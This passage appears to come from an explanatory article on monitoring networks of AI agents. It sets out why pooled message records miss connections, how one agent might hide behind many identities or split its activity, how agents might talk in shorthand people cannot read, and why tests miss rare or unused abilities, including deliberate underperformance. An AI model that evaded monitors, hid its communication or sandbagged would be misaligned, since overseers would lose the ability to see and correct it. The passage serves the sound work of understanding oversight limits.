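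Organisations could pool their records of agents' messages, but if only some take part, the records can miss many of the connections between agents. Suppose the participating organisations run 30% of the agents, spread at random through the network. If they can match up only messages between their own agents, they will see 9% of all connections. In a tightly connected group of 20, they would run about 6 agents and see 15 of the 190 pairs, and this visible part could look like an ordinary small team. If they also record their agents' messages to outside agents, they will see 51% of all connections, but none between outside agents.

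It may also be unclear how many agents there are. Reid and colleagues describe how one agent could register under many identities, which might look like a tightly connected group. It could also divide its activity among these identities so that none stands out. Reid and colleagues suggest linking every agent to a verified human owner, but in an open network nobody can force all owners to register. Agents may also come to communicate in shorthand that people cannot read. A graph would then still show that a group was active, but not what it was doing.

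Reid and colleagues list several methods that might work with incomplete information, such as monitoring by volunteers and combining statistics from separate organisations, but say they are at an early stage. It is also unsettled who would run them. In the meantime, organisations can share reports of new capabilities they observe, so that when one company discovers a capability, the others at least know what to test for.

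### What monitoring cannot see

Even an operator with a full view of its agents sees only what its tests and questions reveal. Suppose an agent learns to do a kind of task that makes up one in a thousand of the tasks it might encounter. A test of 390 randomly chosen tasks has a 68% chance of including none of that kind. In a much larger test that included them in proportion, doing all of them correctly would raise the agent's score by at most 0.1 percentage points. Detecting such a gain requires testing for that kind of task specifically, so someone has to think of it in advance.

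An ability can also go unnoticed because the agent has no reason to use it. SND revealed the two robots' shielding formation because they kept it after the wind stopped. If they had returned to their old formation, a measurement in calm air could have looked the same as before they learned the skill. An operator can look for unused abilities by changing the conditions, such as by bringing back the wind, restoring a tool or giving an agent a different partner, but cannot try every combination. An agent may also score below its ability, on purpose or by accident, so a low score does not set an upper limit on what it can do.
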